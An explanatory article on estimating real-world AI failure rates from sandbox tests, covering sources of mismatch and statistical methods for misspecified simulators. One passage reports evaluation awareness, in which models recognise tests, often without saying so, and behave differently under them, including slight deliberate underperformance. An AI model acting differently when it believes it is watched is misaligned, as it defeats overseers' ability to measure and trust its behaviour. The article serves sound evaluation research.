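# Estimating Real-World Failure Rates of AI Systems from Simulated Tests, and What Error-Adjustment Terms Can Correct

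## Failure rates, test environments and the gap between them

Before release, developers test AI systems in artificial environments, usually called sandboxes, such as physics simulators for robots, mock websites and databases for software agents, and language models that play customers for chatbots. Sandbox tests are cheap and harmless, and they produce a count of failures. Companies and regulators mostly want to know how often the system will fail once people use it. Estimating that rate from sandbox failures is an awkward statistical problem, because a sandbox always differs from the world in some respects and the developer rarely knows all of them.

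Suppose a shop plans to use an agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, to handle refund requests. The agent completes 1,000 sandbox runs, each with a simulated customer and a copy of the order database. In one run, it refunds an order that the shop's policy excludes. The shop needs to estimate how often this will happen with real customers, but the test alone doesn't guarantee that the rate will be even roughly one in a thousand.

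### Defining the deployment failure rate

The deployment failure rate is the share of real uses in which a defined failure occurs. This definition leaves four choices open, and different choices can give very different rates for the same agent.

The shop has to decide what counts as a failure, including whether a wrong refund counts if a clerk reverses it an hour later or the payment system blocks it. It also has to choose the unit of use. If the agent makes an error in 1 of 1,000 turns (single replies), and turns fail independently, then a conversation of 20 turns contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as a failure in 1 of 1,000 turns or in about 1 of 50 conversations.

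A failure rate also depends on who uses the system and for what. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people work through retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent failed in 49.4% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and in 60.6% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a shop's overall rate would depend on who its customers are. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. The failure rate in deployment is harder still to estimate, since real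 uses may not resemble the test questions at all.

The last component is the measurement, the procedure for deciding whether a given use was a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's replay study, gives a full specification: 20 categories of misbehaviour, a rate per 100,000 assistant turns, a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic that excludes business accounts and conversations with file attachments, and a fixed automated grader for each category. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

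### Four sources of mismatch

Mismatch is any systematic difference between sandbox and deployment. In 1963, the social scientists Campbell and Stanley asked "to what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an experimental effect generalises (quoted in *External Validity*, 2015). These correspond closely to the inputs, environment, system and failure detector in AI testing, each of which can differ between sandbox and deployment.

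The same agent can have different failure rates on different inputs. Suppose the refund agent never fails on routine requests and fails on 1% of unusual ones. In a sandbox where 10% of requests are unusual, it fails once per 1,000 runs. If 40% of real requests are unusual, it fails 4 times per 1,000 in deployment. Real test suites are often deliberately much less representative than this. One OpenAI suite consists of user prompts that had earlier provoked misbehaviour. On it, GPT-5.4 produced unsafe output in the harassment category 21% of the time, while Williams and colleagues measured 63 cases per 100,000 turns in production, or 0.06%. The suite is used for stress-testing, so its percentages don't estimate how often users encounter the problem.

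An unfaithful environment may have faulty tools, faulty physics or unrealistic people. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on professional tasks in which a language model generated the reply to every tool call. The agents completed 67.9% of tasks on average when Google's Gemini Flash generated the replies, and 29.3% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. This comparison favors Gemini Flash, because Hu and colleagues had used it to check that the tasks were solvable. But the transcripts also show faults in the GPT-5.2 simulator. In a hospital task, its output included two empty rooms that were not in the specification, and the agent moved a patient into one of them instead of the assigned room. Faulty physics in a robot simulator can also make test results misleading. In *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a robot control program dropped an object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated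 attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easily knocked away.

Simulated users tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 human participants and kept the agent and the scoring rule fixed. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its failure rate with people, 36.4%, was therefore 1.6 times the lowest rate in simulation, 22.2%. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, against 15% for people, and it almost never sent the short messages that made up 29% of human turns. The participants were paid recruits playing a customer from written instructions, so even the 36.4% is not a deployment rate. Simulation can also overstate failure. Seshadri and colleagues found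 that an agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, so adding or subtracting one fixed amount cannot correct both errors.

Sandboxes also impose limits that may not exist in deployment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept improving as the agent was allowed to process more text, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). A test that stops the agent earlier understates what it can do, which matters a lot if the failure being measured is a successful attack.

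A system may act differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models they were under evaluation shifted all three behaviours in the study. The models distorted information less and took risky paths less often, but they underperformed slightly more. Models can often recognise a test without being told. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, and 5.4% of those from production.

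How much this recognition changes failure rates remains disputed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that it inflated refusals by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a safety benchmark. Checking a model's reasoning for mentions of a test does not resolve the question either. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, while its unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. More realistic tests may not solve the problem, because many dangerous failures can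 arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, as the institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), so the task alone may reveal that it is a test.

Finally, the failure detector may have different information in the sandbox and in deployment. A sandbox check can compare the final database with the correct one, or read an object's exact position in a simulator. In deployment, the developer has logs, complaints and perhaps an automated grader. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of thirteen learned detectors for robot failures, in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on real failures and on real successes, where guessing scores 0.5). Even a check with full access to the database may measure the wrong thing. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged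 that 70.6% of the runs τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures were successes, and that a third of the runs it had marked as successes were failures or only partial successes.

For rare failures, small detector errors do great damage. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the detector's sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags) and q₀ its specificity (the share of non-failures that it leaves alone). The detector then reports, on average, the rate

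p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose the refund agent fails in exactly 1 of 1,000 uses in both the sandbox and deployment, the sandbox check is perfect, and the deployment grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The grader will flag about 10.9 failures per 1,000 uses, and more than nine in ten of them will be false alarms. The agent's failure rate will therefore appear to be about eleven times as high after release.

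*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation for θ, giving (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for automated graders. It works if the developer knows q₀ and q₁, but at low failure rates it requires very accurate values. If the grader's true specificity is 99.1% and the developer enters 99%, the corrected estimate is slightly below zero.

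### Ranking, direction and rate

Developers use sandbox results for three purposes, and mismatch between the sandbox and deployment affects some more than others. The least demanding is ranking several systems. It requires only that the worse system in deployment also looks worse in the sandbox, so any distortion that preserves the order is harmless. Hickok found that a simulator put five robot control systems in the same order as the real arm did, while overstating their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Five systems and 45 layouts are limited evidence, but a larger study had a similar result. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a simulator built on a video-generation model with more than 1,600 real trials and found that it ranked systems accurately but underestimated their success rates. Rankings become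 unreliable if the simulator is bad enough or the systems perform similarly. Hu and colleagues found that two capable simulators disagreed on 4 of 28 pairs of agents, all involving mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them.

Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common after a release is harder, because time passes between the two measurements. Suppose the shop's current agent fails in 2 of 1,000 sandbox runs and its successor in 1.5. On the same real customers, the two would fail 8 and 6 times per 1,000, so the sandbox has ranked them correctly. But if customers bring the new agent harder requests, its actual rate may be 9 per 1,000, and the shop will see more wrong refunds than before even though the successor is the better agent. Successive versions also tend to be more alike than agents from across the field, so a smaller error is enough to make the prediction wrong.

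Estimating the rate is the hardest of the three, because a distortion common to both systems partly cancels out in a comparison but remains in full in a single absolute estimate. A natural measure of accuracy is the error factor, the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. If the forecast is 1.5 per 1,000 and the actual rate is 9 per 1,000, the error factor is 6. Williams and colleagues call calibration of the rate the "most ambitious measure of success", since a forecaster who gets the rates right also gets the direction right.

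### What one failure in 1,000 runs supports

Even if the sandbox were a perfect copy of the shop, one failure in 1,000 runs would leave the failure rate uncertain. Statisticians have terms for describing how uncertain it is.

The likelihood of a candidate failure rate θ is the probability of getting the observed data if θ were the true rate. For one failure in 1,000 independent runs, it equals 1000·θ·(1 − θ)⁹⁹⁹, which is 37% for a rate of 1 per 1,000, about 3% for 5 per 1,000 and 0.04% for 10 per 1,000. This result nearly rules out a rate of 10 per 1,000 but leaves 5 per 1,000 plausible.

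A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions of the experiment. The textbook method, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −1 to 3 per 1,000, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this method is unreliable on small samples, where the Wilson interval works well. Having only one failure causes a similar problem, even in a thousand runs. The Wilson interval here is 0.2 to 5.6 per 1,000, so its upper end is about thirty times its lower end.

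Bayesian statistics combines the test results with what the developer believed beforehand. The prior is a distribution of belief over possible failure rates before the test. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of belief after the test. If experience with similar agents is equivalent to 1,000 earlier runs with 4 failures, and the test adds 1 failure in 1,000 runs, the posterior averages 5 failures in 2,000, or 2.5 per 1,000. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior. Given the prior and the model, the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

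Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter if the developer repeated the test. With a true sandbox rate of 1 per 1,000, about 37% of such tests would show no failures and 8% would show three or more. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over repetitions and the quantity it is supposed to estimate. If the sandbox is not a perfect copy, and the agent fails 5 times per 1,000 with real customers but once per 1,000 in the sandbox, the bias is −4 per 1,000. Running the sandbox a million times would narrow the confidence interval to roughly 0.94 to 1.06 per 1,000 but would not change the bias, so the developer would have a precise estimate that is too low by a factor of 5.

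Sandbox tests are easy to repeat, so variance is a smaller problem than bias. Removing the bias requires information from outside the sandbox, either some real uses with known outcomes or well-founded knowledge of how the sandbox differs from deployment. Both are usually scarce before release. The question is when a correction based on so little information can turn a sandbox failure rate into a good estimate of the deployment failure rate.

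## Simulation-based inference when the simulator is wrong

Like the shop, epidemiologists, cell biologists and astronomers often have a simulator that imitates part of the world, a limited number of real observations, and good reason to think that the simulator is wrong in places. Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods that estimate unknown quantities by comparing real data with simulator output, without requiring a formula for the probability of the data.

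The likelihood of one failure in 1,000 independent runs has a simple formula, but no one could compute the likelihood of a log of 200 refund conversations. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of customer replies, tool responses and agent choices that could have produced the log, and there are too many to add up. The shop can instead run the sandbox as often as it likes, under any settings, and use those runs in place of a formula.

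### What the sandbox's parameters are

The unknowns in simulation-based inference are the simulator's parameters, the settings its user can change. Statisticians write them as θ, so from here on we write the failure rate as r. For the refund sandbox, θ might be the share of customers with unusual requests and the share of order lookups that return an outdated record. The shop knows neither before launch. The real data, y, might be logs of 200 conversations from a small pilot. Two logs are never identical, so the shop compares them through a few summary statistics, S(y), such as the share of conversations that run long. For a robot, θ might include friction and the weight of the bin, and y might be 20 trials on a real arm.

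The sandbox's failure rate is a function of its settings, r(θ), rather than one of the parameters, because it results from running the agent under those settings. Inference produces a posterior for θ, and the shop forecasts the deployment failure rate by averaging r(θ) over that posterior.

This forecast also assumes that, under the right settings, the agent fails as often in the sandbox as in the world. In the earlier example, the agent fails on 1% of unusual requests in the sandbox and on no others. If the shop correctly infers that 40% of real requests are unusual, it will forecast 4 failures per 1,000 requests. But if real unusual requests are harder than simulated ones, and the agent fails on 3% of them, the actual rate will be 12 per 1,000, even though the estimate of θ was correct.

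### Three methods

The simplest method is rejection approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). The shop draws a candidate θ from the prior, runs the sandbox at that setting to get a simulated dataset x as large as the real one, and computes the distance ρ between the two sets of summaries. It keeps the candidate if

ρ(S(x), S(y)) ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance, and otherwise discards it. After many repetitions, the kept candidates are a sample from an approximate posterior,

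π_ε(θ | S(y)) ∝ π(θ) · Pr[ρ(S(x), S(y)) ≤ ε | θ],

where π(θ) is the prior. The probability of landing close to the real data stands in for the likelihood.

Suppose that in the sandbox every unusual request leads to a long conversation and no other request does, and that 80 of the 200 pilot conversations were long. The shop tries a share of 10%, gets 22 long conversations and discards that share. It tries 37%, gets 77 and keeps it. Most of the kept shares will lie between about 33% and 47%, which gives a forecast of 3.3 to 4.7 failures per 1,000.

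A small tolerance improves the approximation but discards most of the runs. In an example from *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026), only 30 of 2,000 simulations came close enough to keep. Each additional summary makes a close match rarer. Many users therefore keep a fixed share of the simulations, such as the closest 1%, but this keeps them even when they are all far from the real data.

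Bayesian synthetic likelihood, which builds on a method that Wood proposed in 2010, fits a normal distribution to the simulated summaries. At a given θ, the shop simulates m pilots and computes the mean μ(θ) of their summaries and the covariance matrix Σ(θ), which records how much each summary scatters and how the summaries vary together. The likelihood of the real summaries is then approximately the normal density

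g(S(y) | θ) = N(S(y); μ(θ), Σ(θ)).

In the example, simulated pilots with 40% unusual requests have 80 long conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. With 30%, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 6.5, so the real count of 80 is 3.1 standard deviations above the average and its density is about 110 times lower than with 40%. The Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm combines these densities with the prior and moves between settings, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The normal approximation is reasonable for averages over many conversations but poor for counts of rare events, such as failures in a small pilot. Synthetic likelihood handles many summaries better than ABC does, but it requires m simulated datasets for each setting it visits.

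Neural posterior estimation trains a neural network to produce the posterior directly. The shop draws N settings from the prior, simulates one dataset at each and stores the pairs (θᵢ, S(xᵢ)). The network takes summaries as input and outputs a probability distribution over settings, q_φ(θ | S), where φ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises

L(φ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q_φ(θᵢ | S(xᵢ)).

This loss falls when the network assigns a high probability to the setting that produced each dataset. After training, the shop enters the real summaries and can reuse the network for next month's logs without further simulation. A related method, neural likelihood estimation, trains a network to predict summaries from settings and uses its output as the likelihood.

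Neural methods learn from every run, including those that ABC would throw away, but their estimates can be biased when the simulator is imperfect. Wang, Kelly and colleagues (2024) fitted models of tumour growth and cell invasion to real data in *A Comprehensive Guide to Simulation-based Inference in Computational Biology*. Neural methods needed far fewer simulations but tended to give biased estimates, even in versions designed to tolerate a wrong simulator. ABC and synthetic likelihood became substantially more accurate as the number of simulations grew.

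### Compatibility and the pseudo-true value

All of these methods assume that the simulator could have produced the real data at some setting. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, review what happens when it could not. They use the binding function,

b(θ) = E[S(x) | θ],

which gives the average summaries that the simulator produces at each setting. The corresponding average for the real process is b* = E[S(y)]. The simulator is incompatible with the data if

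ε* = inf_θ d(b*, b(θ)) > 0,

where d is a distance and "inf" means the smallest value that it can approach across all settings. If ε* = 0, the simulator is compatible.

An unrealistic simulator can still be compatible. If the only summary is the share of long conversations, the sandbox is compatible as long as some setting reproduces the real share, even if the simulated customers write nothing like people. The sandbox is more likely to be incompatible as the shop adds summaries, especially once summaries outnumber parameters. For example, people often send short messages, but the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied almost never did. If the sandbox's customers behave the same way at every setting, adding the share of short messages as a summary will make the sandbox incompatible.

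An incompatible simulator has no true parameter value to find. The best available substitute is the pseudo-true value,

θ* = argmin_θ d(b*, b(θ)),

the setting at which the simulator comes closest to reality. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, proved that rejection ABC concentrates on this value as data accumulate, provided that the tolerance shrinks towards ε* and not towards zero. They also showed that the pseudo-true value depends on the choice of distance, which would not matter in the long run if the simulator were correct.

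Suppose the shop adds a second summary, the share of conversations in which the agent opens the policy document. In the sandbox, the agent opens it for unusual requests only, so both summaries equal u, the share of unusual requests, and b(u) = (u, u). In the real logs, 40% of conversations are long, but the agent opens the document in 80%. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is smallest at u = 60%, which gives a forecast of 6 failures per 1,000. If the shop weights the squared error in length three times as heavily, the minimum moves to 50% and the forecast to 5. The forecast from length alone was 4. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because each forecast comes from minimizing a different distance.

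Methods that use the full likelihood also have a pseudo-true value. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

∫ p*(y) log[p*(y) / p(y | θ)] dy,

where p* is the real distribution of the data. The divergence measures how much less probability the simulator gives to typical real data than the real process does. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes the result as "wrong-yet-interpretable" and warns that neural posterior estimation may simply be inaccurate. Theory offers little help here. Kelly and colleagues noted in 2025 that neural methods lacked the rigorous results under misspecification that exist for ABC and synthetic likelihood. The network has learned only from simulated summaries, so if the real ones lie outside that range, it has to extrapolate. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust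 Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, identify this extrapolation as a cause of unreliable posteriors.

### Why more data makes a wrong answer more confident

It would be natural to expect a wrong simulator's posterior to become wider as evidence against the simulator builds up. Usually it becomes narrower, because Bayes' rule only compares settings with one another. After n independent observations, the ratio between the likelihoods of two settings is roughly

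p(y | θ₁) / p(y | θ₂) ≈ e^(nΔ),

where Δ is the difference between their KL divergences from reality. Suppose θ₁ is closer by 0.05 per conversation. After 20 conversations, the data favour it by a factor of 2.7, and after 200 by a factor of 22,000. Both settings may be badly wrong, but any misfit that they share cancels out of the ratio. The posterior therefore narrows around the pseudo-true value even if the simulator fits terribly there.

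In a simple experiment, Frazier, Robert and Rousseau showed how misleading the width of a posterior can be. They generated 1,000 datasets of 100 numbers each, with a true mean of 1, then estimated the mean with a simulator that fixed the variance at 1. They used the sample mean and variance as summaries. One method they used was regression adjustment, a popular refinement of ABC. It fits a line relating the kept settings to their simulated summaries, then shifts each setting along the line to correct for the remaining difference between its summaries and the real ones.

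When the true variance was 1, the 95% credible intervals from regression-adjusted ABC contained the true mean 94% of the time. When it was 3, they contained it only 46% of the time. Their average width was 0.38 in both cases, but with a variance of 3, an interval needs to be about 0.68 wide to account for sampling noise alone. Plain rejection ABC did better, with intervals that widened from 0.47 to 0.62 and still contained the true mean 91% of the time. Regression adjustment did worse because it extended the fitted line to summaries that the simulator could not produce. The adjustment can also produce impossible estimates, such as a negative share of unusual requests.

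Frequentist confidence sets have a related problem. A standard way to build one is to test each value of θ and keep those that the test does not reject. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, point out that if the simulator is wrong, no value of θ is true, so the set loses its guarantee. They develop confidence sets for the pseudo-true value, which they call the projection parameter. These can give the shop a valid range for the best-fitting share of unusual requests, but the failure rate at that share may still differ from the rate in deployment.

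### An example in which the methods disagree

Kelly and colleagues compare the methods on a small problem with an obvious sensible answer. The simulator is a moving-average model,

y_t = w_t + θw_{t−1},

where the w_t are independent standard normal draws and θ lies between −1 and 1. Each value shares some noise with the one before it, so neighbouring values are correlated unless θ = 0. The real data come from a stochastic-volatility model, a type of model for financial returns:

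y_t = e^(z_t/2) · u_t, with z_t = ω + κz_{t−1} + σ_v·v_t,

where u_t and v_t are also independent standard normal draws. In this process, the size of the fluctuations drifts over time, but neighbouring values are uncorrelated. Kelly and colleagues generated 100 observations with ω = −0.76, κ = 0.90 and σ_v = 0.36. Their prior treated all values of θ as equally likely.

The summaries are the sample variance and the autocovariance, which is the average product of neighbouring values. The binding function is b(θ) = (1 + θ², θ), while the real process has b* ≈ (0.0007, 0). The simulator can match the autocovariance exactly, but its variance is never below 1, so it is incompatible, with ε* ≈ 1. The ordinary distance is smallest at θ = 0, which is also the answer an analyst would want, since neighbouring values in the real data are uncorrelated.

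Rejection ABC settles around 0 and gets closer to it as the tolerance shrinks and the number of simulations grows. The theory predicts this, since the method used the ordinary distance.

Synthetic likelihood gives a posterior with more than one peak, concentrated away from 0, because it measures the mismatch relative to the simulator's own scatter, Σ(θ), which changes with θ. *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (Frazier, Nott and Drovandi, 2021) gives formulas for this scatter, and the effect can be calculated from them. With 100 observations, the simulated sample variance has a standard deviation of about 0.14 at θ = 0 and 0.35 at θ = ±1. The simulated variance is too high by 1 at θ = 0 and by 2 at θ = ±1, so the error is 7.1 standard deviations at θ = 0 but only 5.8 at θ = ±1.

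The autocovariance is also wrong at θ = ±1, but the two summaries are strongly correlated there in the simulator, so the second error adds little to the first. The combined mismatch is 7.1 standard deviations at θ = 0 and 6.3 at θ = ±1. If the real summaries equal their expected values, the normal formula makes θ = ±1 about 45 times as likely as θ = 0. With 1,000 observations, the factor would exceed 10²⁰.

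Frazier, Nott and Drovandi also varied the degree of mismatch and found that the posterior changed shape. With large samples and a real variance of 0.01, the posterior was concentrated at the ends of the range. At 0.10 and 0.25 it had two peaks inside the range, at 0.50 it was flat around zero, and at 0.75 and above it was roughly normal. For data from one stochastic-volatility process, the posterior had a single peak near 0 with 100 observations and two well-separated peaks with 1,000. They used the exact mean and variance of the summaries, so simulation noise could not have caused these shapes.

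The two neural methods gave opposite results. Neural likelihood estimation behaved like synthetic likelihood, because the simulated summaries are approximately normal, and its posterior concentrated at the edge of the range. Neural posterior estimation performed well, with a posterior near 0, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the training data contained nothing like a series with a variance of 0.0007. The network was extrapolating, and Kelly and colleagues consider it hard to predict how either neural method will behave in such cases. They also show that adding adjustment terms to synthetic likelihood moves its posterior back towards 0.

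If θ were a sandbox setting that affected the failure rate, the shop's forecast would depend on which of these methods the shop used.

### Checks for a wrong simulator

A posterior predictive check is the most widely applicable test. The analyst draws parameter settings from the posterior, simulates a dataset at each, and checks whether the real data are typical of the simulated datasets. The moving-average model fails badly, because its simulated variances are around 1 or higher and the real variance is 0.0007. The check also shows which summary is responsible. In this case, simulating from the prior would have revealed the problem before any inference.

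A failed check can result from either a wrong simulator or a poorly trained network. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) notes that analysts can often reduce one of these problems by making the other worse. More accurate simulators tend to be slower, so they produce fewer training examples for the network.

Some common tests of neural methods cannot detect a wrong simulator. In a calibration test, the analyst simulates data at known settings and checks, for example, that 90% credible intervals contain the true setting 90% of the time. Dax and colleagues point out that these tests use only simulated observations. Even a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass.

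Frazier, Robert and Rousseau proposed two checks for ABC. The first uses the acceptance rate, the share of simulations that fall within the tolerance. If the simulator is compatible and has one parameter, the acceptance rate falls roughly linearly as the tolerance shrinks. If the simulator is incompatible, the rate drops to almost zero once the tolerance is below ε*, because no parameter value can bring the simulations that close to the data. This check can miss moderate errors. In their experiment with a simulator that fixed the variance at 1, the curve looked fairly straight until the true variance exceeded about 1.33.

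Their other check compares the results of plain ABC and regression adjustment, which should nearly agree if the simulator is correct. The analyst repeats the comparison on data from the simulator itself and treats a difference as suspicious if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those differences. When Frazier, Robert and Rousseau compared posterior means, this check detected the wrong simulator in 96% of trials with a true variance of 2 and in 99% with a true variance of 3. These errors are large and the model is very simple, so the detection rates may not carry over to a sandbox with dozens of imperfections.

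Distance tests compare real and simulated data more directly. Kelly and colleagues describe one that uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions using only samples from each. The analyst rejects the simulator if the discrepancy is larger than simulated datasets normally produce. The analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated data. High accuracy suggests that the simulator fails to reproduce some feature of the real data.

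With few real observations, such tests often miss substantial errors. Suppose customers complain in 10% of sandbox conversations and 20% of real ones. With 20 real conversations, a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the sandbox's rate only if at least five contained complaints. That would happen 37% of the time. With 200 conversations, the test would detect the difference about 99% of the time.

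Even a sandbox that passes every check can give the wrong failure rate, because the checks cover only the summaries the analyst chose. The failure count is rarely much use as a summary. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000, a pilot of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no failures. At half that rate, the chance is 90%, so a pilot without failures barely distinguishes the two rates.

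## Choosing summary statistics that survive the mismatch

A wrong simulator can still give useful estimates if the analyst compares it with real data only on features that it reproduces well. Kelly and colleagues point out that the simplest fix in the moving-average example is to drop the variance, which the simulator cannot match, and keep the autocovariance.

Dropping a summary requires knowing which one is at fault. In the refund example, the shop forecasts 4 failures per 1,000 if it keeps only the share of long conversations (40%), and 8 if it keeps only the share in which the agent opened the policy document (80%). Each summary is compatible on its own, so a compatibility check cannot show which one to drop. The shop has to find out why they disagree, for example by reading some routine conversations in which the agent opened the document.

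### Summaries chosen by hand

Some summaries tolerate faulty data much better than others. Suppose ordinary conversations average 8 turns, but 5% of the real logs come from a broken chat window that resends the last message until the log reaches 200 turns. The mean rises to 17.6 turns, while the median moves only from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of ordinary conversations. Statisticians measure this tolerance by the breakdown point, the share of the data that must be corrupt before an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. It is 50% for the median, but a single extreme value can make the mean arbitrarily wrong.

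Discarding information in this way can improve an estimate. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1990 example from Doksum and Lo in which the posterior based on all the data does not converge to the true value as data accumulate, but the posterior based on well-chosen summaries does. However, the median protects only against faults in a minority of the data, so if every simulated customer is more patient than a real one, the median conversation is as wrong as the mean.

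A domain expert can sometimes identify misleading summaries. Kelly and colleagues describe a procedure by Bharti, Filstroff and Kaski (2022) that consults an expert step by step while selecting summaries, so that the expert can exclude the misleading ones. For instance, the shop's support manager might know that real customers often leave a chat open over lunch, which makes its duration in minutes a useless summary. Weinstein and Miller (2023) automate part of this judgement with a method that searches for aspects of the data that the model describes well and uses a flexible background model to account for the rest.

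A less drastic option is to keep an unreliable summary but limit which parameters it can influence. Suppose θ₁ is the share of unusual requests, θ₂ is the share of order lookups that return an outdated record, S₁ is a trustworthy summary that depends on θ₁, and S₂ is a doubtful one that depends on both. The shop can use the "cut" posterior,

π(θ₁ | S₁) · π(θ₂ | θ₁, S₂).

Under Bayes' rule, the first factor would be π(θ₁ | S₁, S₂), so errors in S₂ would distort both estimates. Cutting the feedback from S₂ to θ₁ confines the distortion to θ₂. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted the method to simulation-based inference in 2023, but the analyst must still know which summary is unreliable.

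### Learning summaries that the simulator can match

Choosing summaries by hand becomes impractical when the data are long time series or transcripts with thousands of possible features. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) introduced a way to train a neural network to choose them. Huang, Bharti and colleagues observed that a constant summary, such as the number 7 for every dataset, lets any simulator match the real data but carries no information about the parameters. A good summary must therefore be informative as well as easy for the simulator to match.

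Their method trains two networks together. A summary network S_ψ turns a dataset into a few numbers, and an inference network q_φ turns those numbers into a posterior. With N simulated datasets xᵢ, their settings θᵢ and the real data y, training minimises

L(φ, ψ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q_φ(θᵢ | S_ψ(xᵢ)) + λ · MMD².

The first term is the usual loss for neural posterior estimation, which rewards informative summaries. The second is a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy between the simulated summaries and the real one. If s₁, …, s_l are the summaries of l simulated datasets and s_y is the summary of the real data, then, apart from a constant,

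MMD² = (1/l²) Σᵢⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (2/l) Σᵢ k(sᵢ, s_y).

The similarity kernel k(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖²/ℓ²) equals 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with ℓ setting how quickly. The penalty is large if the real summary lies far from the simulated ones, and reaches its minimum if all the summaries coincide. Huang and colleagues first tried the average Euclidean distance instead, but a few distant simulations dominated it, and the posteriors were too wide even when the simulator was correct.

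The weight λ sets the trade-off between information and compatibility. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary neural posterior estimation. If λ is very large, the summaries become nearly constant and the posterior returns to the prior. In a test on a model of animal populations, this happened at λ = 1,000, while values of 0.01 and 0.1 had little effect. Huang and colleagues contaminated 10% or 20% of the observations in this model and in a second time-series model, and their method recovered the true parameters more accurately than ordinary neural estimation. However, they set λ using extra data simulated at the true parameter values, which are unknown in real applications. They suggest using validation data instead, or checking how well the fitted simulator predicts the observations.

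Even with a well-chosen λ, the penalty does not show which compatible summary is right. Suppose the shop's learned summary is a weighted average of two shares, with weight w on long conversations and 1 − w on conversations where the agent opened the policy document. The two shares are equal in the sandbox, so every choice of w is equally informative and w does not affect the first term of the loss. In the real data, the summary is 40% if w = 1 and 80% if w = 0. If the prior treats all shares of unusual requests as equally likely, the penalty is smallest when the real summary is 50%, in the middle of the simulated ones. Training would therefore produce w = 0.75 and a forecast of 5 failures per 1,000, only because 50% is the centre of the prior.

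Huang and colleagues also tested the method on real measurements of radio signals. Their simulator, the Turin model, imitates the echoes that reach a receiver after a transmitter sends a pulse. Its four parameters control when the signal starts, how fast it decays, how often echoes arrive and how much background noise there is. The data were 100 recordings of 801 time points each, and earlier work had shown the model did not fit them. The discrepancy between the fitted model's predictions and the recordings was 0.11 with ordinary neural estimation, 0.09 with another method that models errors in the summaries, and 0.03 with the learned robust summaries.

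This fits substantially better, but nobody knows the true parameter values, so the test cannot show that the estimates were more accurate. The real signals also had several peaks that the simulator did not reproduce under any method.

### Later tests and alternatives

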